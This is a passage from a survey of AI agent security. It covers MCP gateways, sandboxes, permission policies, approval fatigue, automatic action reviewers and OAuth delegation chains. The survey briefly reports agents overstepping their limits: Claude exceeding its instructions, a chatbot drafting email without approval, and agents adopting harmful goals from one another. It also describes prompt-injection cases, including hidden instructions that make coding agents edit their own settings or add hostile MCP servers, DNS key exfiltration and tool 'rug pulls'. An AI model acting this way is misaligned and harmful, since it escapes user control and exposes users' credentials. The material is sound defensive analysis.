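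*GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven such gateways, including one from Amazon's cloud business. They combine tools from several MCP servers and decide how to present them to the model. If two servers give their tools the same name, the gateway has to tell them apart, or a call could go to the wrong one. MCP leaves authorisation to each tool, as *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) notes, so a gateway has to add its own rules.

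The single checkpoint works only if the agent has no tools outside MCP. Pirch and colleagues report that agents increasingly use direct tool integrations, which reopens a problem that had seemed solved. The two routes can also have different protections. For example, IronClaw runs a tool in its sandbox if the agent calls it directly, but not if the call goes through an MCP server. Browser agents are another exception. Meng and colleagues doubt that most websites will offer MCP tools soon, because even encrypted web connections took about two decades to reach a majority of sites.

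A gateway also has little control over what a tool does after receiving an approved call. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), a malicious tool can pass an input check and then start other programs or open files that it never declared. Evidence for tool-level policies is still limited. For example, *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested its policies on 16 MCP-style tools in 20 scenarios and left agents that browse or run code to future work.

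### Containers, virtual machines and network limits

A sandbox restricts a process regardless of which tool call started it. The main choice is how much of the host computer the sandbox shares. Containers are fast and use few resources, but they share the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This exposes less of the host's kernel but slows down programs that make many system calls. Kata Containers gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

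Creating a new virtual machine for every task used to be too slow. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running virtual machines, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds or less, and uses it to give each job its own machine. The extra isolation matters most for agents that run code they have just written or downloaded. *ClawLess* (2026) goes further and assumes that any agent will eventually turn malicious and be able to attack any security mechanism.

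Stronger isolation does not help if the sandbox has an open network connection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes blocking all outgoing traffic by default for agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, and allowing connections only to the tool gateway, the model provider and the DNS service that looks up network addresses. The rules list permitted websites by name because their numerical addresses change. The DNS service needs restrictions too, since the ping attack on Claude Code sent out a stolen key in an address lookup. Any shared service that a sandbox can reach may give an agent access to the outside. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet through a package service.

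Some sandboxes also keep credentials away from the agent. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder. A proxy outside the machine inserts the real credential into requests to approved sites and removes it from the replies. Someone who hijacks the agent can still misuse the account during the task.

A sandboxed agent can also cause harm through systems that run elsewhere. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent that is allowed to start a company's automated build and release process. The agent has few privileges, but the process may hold production passwords and be able to deploy software. In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, which ran each scenario ten times, scripts in such a process leaked secrets in every run without safeguards. The release process therefore needs its own checks on what an agent can start.

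Several companies offer agent sandboxes, including Anthropic and Nvidia, whose versions also filter network traffic. But *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, cites anecdotal evidence that most people who use coding agents don't sandbox them.

### Agents that can change their own settings

A sandbox or approval check is only as reliable as its settings file. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, kept its settings in the user's private folder, along with those of the code editor it worked in. This is usually sensible because most coding agents can write only inside the current project, but Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Amp could write outside it without asking the developer.

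A hidden instruction in a source file could make Amp add commands to the list it ran without approval. It could also make Amp add a hostile MCP server to its settings, and Amp would start that server immediately, running the attacker's code on the developer's machine. This is another weakness of relying on an MCP gateway, because an agent that can edit its list of servers can add one that the gateway doesn't cover. Johann Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within a few days.

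Rehberger found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot and in Amazon's coding agent Kiro. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* (2025), Amazon had fixed Kiro by early August. Locking each agent out of its own settings isn't always enough, because two coding agents on one machine can change each other's settings, as in another of Rehberger's attacks (Willison, 2025). An operating system rule that stops both agents from changing either settings file would prevent this. The agents' own checks might not, because each agent's developer would have to know where every other agent keeps its settings.

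*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends requiring a person to approve any edits to such files. NemoClaw builds its settings into the container, and Pirch and colleagues could not change them. They changed IronClaw's settings, even though IronClaw runs many of its tools in a sandbox.

### Rival designs or layers

A company could combine most of these designs as layers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to consist of several checkpoints, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, as long as together they achieve complete mediation.

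Podala Narasimha's design deliberately repeats some checks. The tool gateway inspects each call, and the Kubernetes server that carries out the changes applies its own rules to requests from agents. One of these rules stops an agent from shutting down a service by reducing its number of running copies to zero. If an attacker steals a credential and bypasses the gateway by contacting the server directly, the server's rules still apply. The paper supports this repetition only by reasoning and gives no measurements of attacks blocked or added delay.

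*AgentKernel* connects the layers more closely. A high-level check uses the agent's identity, the source of the inputs and the tool's declared requirements to produce a list of permitted operations, which the kernel enforces while the tool runs. For the invoice, the kernel could let the tool open one file and contact the mail service, and block everything else. The kernel could not check the recipient inside the encrypted connection, so the gateway or the proxy still has to enforce that rule.

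The designs differ in which software they treat as trusted. Pirch and colleagues have the agent's runtime act as the kernel, so a flaw in it can defeat the rules. Podala Narasimha assumes an attacker controls the agent's whole process, and Tran and colleagues put their checks in a separate program. Keeping the checks outside the runtime looks safer for now, since Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw within about five months of its release. They also criticise all four agents for running file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that handles untrusted input.

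The designs also depend on different people to describe the actions. A company can write the invoice rule itself, because it owns the customer records and can choose its assistant's tools. If the assistant pays a bill on a supplier's website, a ceLLMate-style rule needs an accurate sitemap of that site. Meng and colleagues expect the supplier or another trusted party to provide it.

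## Writing permissions and asking for human approval

Wherever a company checks an agent's actions, it needs a policy to check them against. Almost everyone who writes about agent security wants that policy to follow least privilege. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app, because the permissions an agent needs depend on a request the user hasn't typed yet and may change with the next request.

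### Permissions for one GitLab issue

A policy has to change during a session, as in the GitLab request mentioned earlier. For "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", Christodorescu and colleagues would let the agent open the issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session.

The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. If the system keeps the old permissions when it adds the new one, the agent can still comment while it reads text that strangers may have written, and an instruction hidden in that text could make it post in the user's name. The permission to write should therefore end once the agent has posted its comment.

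The second policy is harder to work out than the first, because the agent's context now contains text from the GitLab page. A model that reads this context to decide on new permissions might follow an attacker's instruction to grant too many. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the context and predicting the policy from scratch, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned.

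Another option is to derive the policy only from the user's messages and let the agent keep its context. That works for the summary of issue 745. It fails if the user asks for a summary of "the issue this one depends on", because that issue's number appears only on the page, where an attacker could have put it. The system then has to trust the page or ask the user.

For longer sessions, Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages that allow formal reasoning, so that software can work out how each new rule changes the agent's overall privileges. For example, permission to read a private project may be harmless by itself but risky if an earlier rule lets the agent comment on public ones.

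### Rules from administrators and users

An administrator can set limits for a whole company, but the same rule rarely suits everyone. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would be too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share those details.

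Users can write their own rules, often in plain language. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where developers leave instructions for the agent. It also has permission settings that block actions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) identified 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Only about 4 to 16 per cent had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A permission setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in setting can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens". The controls match commands and file paths, and cannot recognise a secret inside a file.

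The search missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files that a person read in full, so the percentages describe only the rules it found. Even where a control exists, the developer may not have switched it on. The larger problem is that both kinds of rule look the same in the file, so a developer can write "never" and wrongly assume that something will enforce it.

A simpler approach is to let users choose from fixed options. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action, and a second group decided only the cases that a model escalated. The third group began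 by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of excess actions, about 40 per cent. The group that reviewed everything blocked 59.6 per cent, and the group with the automated review blocked 53.9 per cent. Only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

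Most participants in the third group had put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, all 31 people who were asked let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task had not called for it. Participants may also have been more relaxed because no real money or data was at risk.

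### Rules that a model writes

A model can save the user effort by writing the policy from the task. The models tested with ceLLMate, the browser extension that checks web requests, nearly always chose the right policies from a ready-made list. Writing new rules is harder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a result for AgentSpec, a language for rules that take effect when an agent attempts a specified kind of action. Rules written by a model had a recall of 70.96 per cent, so the model left out nearly three in ten of the necessary rules. Users may not notice a missing rule, because nothing interrupts the agent when it takes an action the rule would have stopped.

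*AutoCedar* (2026) reports better results for requirements that someone has already written down. It produces policies in Cedar, an open policy language from Amazon, in four steps:

1. It splits the requirements into small conditions, each expressing one requirement in Cedar.
2. A person or a model approves each condition, and the system calculates a target from them.
3. A model writes a policy, and a verifier checks it against the target.
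4. If the check fails, the verifier's result tells the model whether to tighten, loosen or extend the policy, and the model tries again.

AutoCedar wrote a policy equivalent to an independently compiled reference policy in 178 of 200 cases. The same model without the verifier did so in 132. In a separate test on 316 access requests derived from three collections of requirements, AutoCedar decided 268 correctly, and direct generation decided 109 correctly.

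These figures aren't directly comparable with AgentSpec's recall because the tasks and measures differ. The verifier shows only that the policy matches the approved conditions. If the user forgot to say that the agent must not delete anything, the policy can pass every check and still allow deletion.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) generates Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and tool definitions. One of its two checks uses a model to judge whether the policy matches the intent of the instructions, so a misinterpretation could still go undetected.

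Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for permissions that individual users can set. Twelve reduce the user's effort, eleven state policies formally and twelve enforce them deterministically, but none achieves all three. Prudentia, which combines labels with requests for approval, comes close but still requires a lot of effort from the user. The review excluded CaMeL and FIDES because their policies are the same for every user.

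### What products used in April 2026

A May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues compares the methods researchers propose with those companies deploy. It covers 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. It groups the ways people take part in an agent's security decisions into five categories.

| Category | What the person does | Papers | Production systems | Plugins |
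|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses an action while the agent waits | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules about what the agent may do | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data, tools or agents as trusted or untrusted, and the system tracks the labels | 8 | 0 | 0 |
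| Intent anchoring | Only states the task, and the system compares the agent's actions with it | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A developer can limit an agent's scope, for example by giving the coding agent Devin access to only one code repository. With runtime approval, the user allows or rejects a command before the agent runs it. Policies can be written as anything from a sentence in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md to rules in a formal language. Many products combine several of these controls, so that a sandbox limits the damage from a careless approval and approvals let users block some of the harmful actions that a loose sandbox would permit.

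Wang and colleagues conclude that human involvement is indispensable. They argue that a request often omits information a model would need to judge an action, and that an attacker may be able to fool the judging model as well as the agent. They cite research in which letting coding agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74 per cent. They also count the 21 products as large-scale evidence, because independent teams all chose to keep people involved.

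The evidence from products is the weakest part of this argument. A company may add an approval prompt because it is easier to build than a system that labels every piece of data, or because it moves responsibility to the user. Teams also copy features from one another, so the 21 products are not independent evidence. Wang and colleagues call the current forms of human participation broken, so the popularity of these forms is a poor guide to whether they work.

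The counts also depend on the researchers' own categories. For example, Claude Code's list of blocked commands counts as both policy specification and scope configuration. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material, but only one coded the rest, which the other spot-checked. They relied on public documents. Their sample of policy papers contains no proposal in which ordinary users write rules in plain language, whereas Michael and Roesner found six such proposals in their own sample.

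The counts of zero are also out of date. Microsoft's Agent Framework and GitHub's Copilot CLI, both among the 21 products, now offer optional trust labels. Two others, Claude Code and Codex, have automatic reviewers that compare an agent's actions with what the user asked for.

### Evidence of approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts may stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which cannot get tired, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives.

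Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product.

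Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who use Codex had the same kind of rule.

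The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval prompts which people click through may create only the "illusion of oversight". People do examine some requests more closely. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, although some of those rejections will be about the plan's quality and not its safety. A plan also gives the user more to judge than a single command does.

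### Automatic reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, usually go to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first stage either allows the action or passes it to a second stage, which reasons about it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

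Codex uses its reviewer when the agent tries to act outside its sandbox. In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so it had to ask the user about only three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

Adoption has been quick. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that, by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, except in a configuration for health data. In May, users were still the default reviewers in Codex, according to OpenAI's documentation.

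Both systems fit the description of intent anchoring because they compare actions with the user's request. One could also call them runtime approval by software instead of a person. Two major products now let a model approve many consequential actions that once needed a person's consent.

The evidence does not support requiring human approval for every routine command. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to testers, more than six times the share that the testers blocked. But its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In the missed cases, it usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says developers who carefully check every command may be less safe with auto mode, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

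Automatic review is also a probabilistic control. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to give deterministic guarantees. Gekker and colleagues advise against using one agent to review another as a main safeguard, because models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots. Auto mode reduces this risk by withholding hostile text from the classifier, but the agent and the classifier may still misunderstand a request in the same way.

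Wang and colleagues argue more convincingly that intent has to come from a person. When Anthropic gave the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Even with the messages, some requests remain ambiguous. If a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches", a better model may still be unable to determine whether that includes the copies on a shared server, so someone has to clarify this before the agent deletes them.

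Users also need to know whether they or a model will decide to approve an action. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, its "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. In one case, the chatbot created an email draft without asking. The only way to prevent this was to remove the chatbot's access to the tool.

### Permissions that expire or depend on risk

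Each click on "always allow" adds to what an agent can do, and few people go back to remove old permissions. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep. Michael and Roesner found that once a user had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, the app offered no way to revoke it for that session. Old sessions stayed in the history and kept their access when the user reopened them.

Adaptive least privilege would grant each permission when a task needs it and revoke it immediately afterwards. This would suit the GitLab example. The Frontier Model Forum considers the idea promising but unresolved, because much of an agent's value comes from recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox. Asking for permission every morning would bring back the fatigue. A company could instead give that one job a standing permission that expires on a set date and doesn't cover other tasks.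 Gekker and colleagues recommend giving agents short-lived identities with permissions for a single task, rather than all of the user's access. The experts they consulted ranked permission frameworks third in importance among AI security priorities.

Other proposals adjust the number of prompts to the risk. RTBAS, a research system, asks for confirmation only for actions it classifies as risky. Wang and colleagues report that it stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2 per cent, but that no product had adopted it. Similarly, Codex asks for approval when an action would reach outside its sandbox. This rule is easy to enforce but measures risk only roughly, since a harmless web request needs approval and deleting the user's unsaved work inside the project may not.

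The timing of a question also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of at the end. Early questions can prevent wasted work, but the agent has to stop and wait for each answer. Gekker and colleagues suggest letting it continue without waiting and undoing its changes if the user refuses. This could work well for file edits, but not for an email that the recipient has already read.

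## Identity, delegation and connections to tools and other agents

Narrow permissions for an agent are useful only if other systems can tell the agent from its user. Often they can't, because users give agents the users' own passwords, logged-in browser sessions and access tokens (strings that let a program use an account). If the email assistant signs in as its user, the mail service lets it do everything the user can and logs each message it sends as the user's.

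### Agents with borrowed credentials

The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, ranks credential sharing as the most pressing threat to agent systems, ahead of any new technical exploit, in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Its members report that private equity firms use assistants to read email and documents with a partner's credentials for acquisition research, and that insurers use agents to decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a hostile document leads such an agent to approve a fraudulent claim, the log lists the adjuster as the approver. Credential sharing also weakens tools that look for stolen accounts, because they assume that each account belongs to one person with fairly steady habits.

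These accounts from members include no figures. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, who could choose several answers about how their agents identify themselves. Of the respondents, 43 per cent said that agents use shared service accounts, 36 per cent that agents have dedicated identities, and 31 per cent that agents use a person's identity.

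Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), makes the survey's best-known result sound stronger than it is. It refers to the 68 per cent who could not tell the two apart "very clearly", some of whom may usually be able to tell. In the same survey, 69 per cent of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

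People share credentials mainly because it is quick. Identity teams told the OpenID Foundation that they get days, not months, to connect an agent to company systems, and some firms keep a vault of tokens that stay valid for four months for agents to use. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of its staff, adds that a fixed API key (a long password for software) works for anyone who finds it, and that people often leave such keys in settings files and logs. The post is most pessimistic about consumers' agents, because an online shop has little control over them and may be unable to tell when one logs in with a customer's password. Work on giving these agents their own way to log in is at an early stage.

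### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth already lets an agent act for a user without having the user's password. The user logs in to an authorisation server, usually run by the service that holds the data or by the user's employer, and approves a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail. The server then gives the agent an access token that covers only those scopes.

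*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine OAuth with other existing standards for agents. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In its design, the access token lists the user as its subject and the agent as its client, so a mail service, for example, can limit the agent separately from the user and record both names.

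The agent also has to prove which agent it is. The draft uses workload identity for this, a method companies already use to identify running software in their internal services. In SPIFFE, a common version, the email assistant might have the identifier `spiffe://example.com/email-assistant`. A provisioning system checks where and how the software is running, then issues a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. Android similarly gives every app its own user ID.

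Kasselman and colleagues require that the model itself never has access to these credentials, much as some sandboxes keep credentials away from the whole agent.

Another standard, RFC 8693, covers token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another suited to the next step. The new token can include an "act" (actor) claim, which identifies the party now acting for the user. One act claim can contain another, so a token can list a chain of agents.

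### A chain from the user to a tool

Suppose the email assistant passes the search for offsite emails to a second agent, which uses a search tool. Each link should receive no more than the previous link had:

*P*(tool) ⊆ *P*(search agent) ⊆ *P*(assistant) ⊆ *P*(user)

Here *P* is the set of permissions and ⊆ means "is contained in". The company might set the limits like this:

| Holder | Permissions | Lifetime of the token |
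|---|---|---|
| User | Read, send and delete mail, and edit the calendar | |
| Email assistant | Read and send mail | 10 minutes |
| Search agent | Read mail | 5 minutes |
| Search tool | Read mail that mentions the offsite | 1 minute |

1. The user approves the assistant's request to read and send mail, and the authorisation server issues the first token.
2. The search agent presents the assistant's token to the server, proves its own identity with its workload credential and asks for permission to read mail only.
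3. The search agent calls the tool. The tool exchanges the token it has received for a narrower one that only the mail server will accept.
4. The mail server checks that token and returns the matching emails.

The last token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "user",
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "scope": "mail.read.offsite",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-tool",
    "act": {
      "sub": "search-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "email-assistant" }
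    }
  }
}
```

Someone who steals the search agent's token can read mail for up to five minutes but can't send any. The tool must not forward the token it was given, because the mail server would receive a token with wider access than the search needs.

The narrowing isn't automatic, because RFC 8693 lets the authorisation server decide what a new token allows. A badly configured server could give the search agent permission to send mail. Ordinary scopes may also be too coarse for a limit such as "mail that mentions the offsite". NIST's post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions. Under RFC 8693, the nested names are only a record. The mail server can base its decision on the current actor, here the search tool, but must not base it on the agents before it.

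Many agents don't have their own credentials. At a July 2026 meeting of an IETF working group on workload identity, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request seems to come from the same source. Other engineers replied that OAuth already has ways to prevent this sharing, such as tokens that work only with a particular private key.

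### Problems that valid tokens don't solve

In the example, suppose the search returns the stranger's "Offsite logistics" email with its hidden instruction. The search agent can't forward the password resets, because it has no permission to send. But it may copy the instruction into its report, which is read by the assistant that does have permission. If the assistant follows the instruction, every token used in the attack is genuine. Identity checks establish which agent made a request, but not whether that agent was misled.

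The standards also don't determine what an agent should be allowed to do for a given user request. Kasselman and colleagues call the request the agent's mission and expect software to translate it into permissions before the agent asks for a token. They leave that translation out of scope, which is understandable in a document about existing standards. The same unsolved problem makes policies for agents hard to write.

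A service can exchange an access token for a transaction token that is valid for a single payment of a fixed amount, so a thief who finds it in a log can't change $40 to $4,000. But the token doesn't check whether the user owes that amount. If a forged invoice has already convinced the agent that the user owes $4,000, the token will be valid for a $4,000 payment.

A workload identity is also little help in predicting how an agent will behave. Two agents can run the same software and model with different system prompts, and one may be far more dangerous than the other. The OpenID Foundation would include this configuration in the agent's identity. It then becomes unclear whether an agent is still the same agent after its prompt changes, and whether it should keep its permissions.

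It is also hard to decide what an agent shared by several people should be able to access. The foundation gives the example of an agent that serves a Slack channel whose twelve members have different access. If the agent is allowed to read only what all twelve can read, adding one new contractor to the channel could make it nearly useless. If it is allowed to read whatever any of them can, the contractor could use it to see the finance director's files. OAuth is designed for one person granting access to one program and has no rule for this case.

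### Revoking access and assigning blame

Short lifetimes are the simplest way to end an agent's access, but they add up along a chain. With the limits in the table, the search agent could exchange the assistant's token just before it expires, and the tool could then exchange the search agent's token just before that expires. Access would last almost 16 minutes from the first approval instead of 10. An authorisation server can prevent this by never issuing a token that expires later than the one exchanged for it.

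Ending access before a token expires is harder. A service can check some tokens itself, which is quick, but it won't find out if one has been revoked. It can instead ask the authorisation server about each token, which adds a call to every request. Kasselman and colleagues allow both methods. They also recommend Shared Signals, an OpenID standard for sending security alerts between systems, and require anyone who receives a revocation alert to stop using the old token without undue delay. In a chain that crosses several companies, each company has to subscribe to the alerts and act on them.

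In Baron's survey, 64 per cent of respondents were moderately or very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. A third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, so some of this confidence may be misplaced. Revoking access is more disruptive when agents borrow credentials, because disabling a shared account stops everything else that uses it. The OpenID Foundation wants companies to be able to cut off one agent without affecting its user or any other agent.

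Approvals need a reliable record too. Under the IETF draft, the authorisation server has to confirm an approval, so a click on "allow" in the agent's own window is not enough to authorise an action. The existing protocol for asking a user through a separate device suits approval before a task better than approval halfway through. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes a newer proposal in which the service about to carry out a sensitive action issues a signed request for approval.

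Even with good records, it can still be unclear who pays for a mistake. A log might show that the search agent, acting for the user, opened a particular email at 10.04, but the loss could fall on the user, the user's employer, the company that built the assistant or the supplier of the tool. The OpenID Foundation suggests learning from payment card networks, which have established rules on liability. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of comments to NIST, the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, asks for records that separate what the person intended from what the agent did. Such records would help in a dispute, but the cost would still have to be divided by courts, contracts or regulators.

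### What MCP requires

Agents probably reach most of the tools in these chains through a protocol such as MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July, still makes authorisation optional. A server can therefore offer its tools to anyone, as Zhou and colleagues found four in ten did, and still comply with the specification.

For remote servers that do support authorisation, the rules are fairly strict:

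- The agent's software has to state which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other.
- A server may not pass the token it receives on to another service.
- The agent's software has to send the token with every request.
- It should ask only for the scopes it needs, and the server should tell it which ones those are.

Suppose the email assistant also uses a weather server run by a criminal. The criminal might try to use the assistant's weather token to read its mail, but a mail server that follows the first rule would refuse the token. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves several systems and sometimes several organisations, which makes this binding more important than it would be between one user and one application.

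The rule for adding permissions fits least privilege less well. If the assistant has permission to read mail and then needs to send some, its software should request a new token that covers both reading and sending. This avoids repeated interruptions, but permissions accumulate during a session because the request doesn't remove those the assistant no longer needs. A company that wants them to expire has to arrange that separately.

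These rules don't cover local servers, which run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the agent's software. Local servers should instead take their credentials from the machine's environment. In practice, this can mean using the fixed keys in local files that NIST's staff warn about.

The July version also removed sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool input. Tool inputs normally pass through the model, so a server shouldn't accept a handle as proof of who is calling.

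MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information through the agent. NIST's staff note that a server could use such a request to collect passwords. The protocol's warning against this helps honest developers, but a malicious server can ignore it.

### Tools and skills as code and instructions

A security team can review an add-on for an ordinary program by examining its code. A tool for an agent also has a description, which the model reads to decide when and how to call the tool. Similarly, a skill contains written instructions for the model and often scripts to run. A review that covers only the code or only the text may miss an attack in the other, such as a description that tells the model to include a password in its next call, or code that sends files to a stranger.

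The OpenID Foundation cites a demonstration by Invariant Labs, a security company, that used this weakness. It is a proof of concept and not a criminal attack, but it worked against two widely used products, the Claude Desktop app and the code editor Cursor. The foundation describes the general method with an MCP server that offers a "random fact of the day":

1. The user installs the server, which looks harmless and at first behaves that way.
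2. The server later changes its behaviour.
3. It can then extract data itself or manipulate how the agent uses other tools that the user trusts.

Invariant Labs' attacks obtained configuration files and SSH keys, which can give access to other computers. Security researchers call a change to a tool after installation a "rug pull", because the user approved a version that no longer exists.

The attack can succeed even if the model never calls the hostile tool. The tool's description enters the same context as the descriptions of the other tools, so it can influence how the model calls them. Checking each tool separately would miss this. OAuth would miss it too, because the trusted tool is authorized for the access it uses.

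A harness could store the tool description that the user approved and ask for approval again if it changes. This would catch a new instruction in the description but not a remote server that changes its code and keeps the same description, so the sandbox and network limits are still necessary. The foundation recommends that suppliers publish signed details of their tools, which would make it harder to impersonate a trusted supplier but would not stop a malicious one.

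### Bad instructions that spread between agents

When one agent's output becomes another's input, hostile text can spread beyond the agent that first read it. The clearest measurements come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested CaMeL on small teams of agents and found that data can become an instruction when one agent passes it to another. Their tests don't show how far an instruction would spread through a large network.

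A simple model illustrates what that depends on. Suppose each hijacked agent sends the instruction to *k* others, and each of those follows it with probability *p*. Each hijacked agent then hijacks *kp* more on average. If an assistant writes to 20 others and 1 per cent of them obey, the average is 0.2 and the attack soon dies out. At 10 per cent the average is 2, and the number of hijacked agents doubles at each step until few new targets are left. Halving the number of agents each one can contact therefore helps as much as making agents half as likely to obey. Real networks will differ, especially if all the agents run the same model.

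The evidence for other multi-agent threats varies a good deal.

| Threat | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One agent passes hostile text to another as a request | Shown in controlled tests |
| Agents take on harmful goals from one another without an attacker | Observed among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
| Sub-agents are indistinguishable from the agent that started them | Described by engineers at the IETF, without measurements |
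| A hijacked agent impersonates others in the chain | Argued by the OpenID Foundation |
| Agents build up more access than any one of them should have | Argued by the OpenID Foundation |

The last two arguments are plausible, since both follow from known weaknesses in how programs share credentials. The foundation doesn't report how often either problem occurs in real multi-agent systems. Companies don't need to wait for that data to give sub-agents their own identities, because doing so also makes logs clearer and access easier to revoke.

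### Where the standards stood in late 2026

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstrations with companies, handles the agency's work on agent identity. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), raised basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last beyond a single task and how to revoke its keys. By mid-November the NCCoE had published a summary of the comments but not yet a draft project description, and NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments. The programme for a talk that month, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), also refers to a planned demonstration.

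The OpenID Foundation had asked NIST for authoritative guidance that people must not share credentials with agents. NIST's staff call the practice "a bad idea in all contexts", but they wrote this in a blog post, and auditors can't hold a company to a blog post. The foundation itself has mostly contributed standards that predate agents, including Shared Signals and OpenID Federation, a system for deciding which credential issuers to trust across organisations.

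The IETF has gone furthest on technical detail. Its workload identity group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and had replaced it with a working-group version by September. By adopting the draft, the group agreed to work on it but did not approve its contents. At a separate July session on whether to form a group on communication between agents, participants supported forming one but not the scope as written (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*). *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed further work on tracing what agents do on a user's behalf across several organisations.

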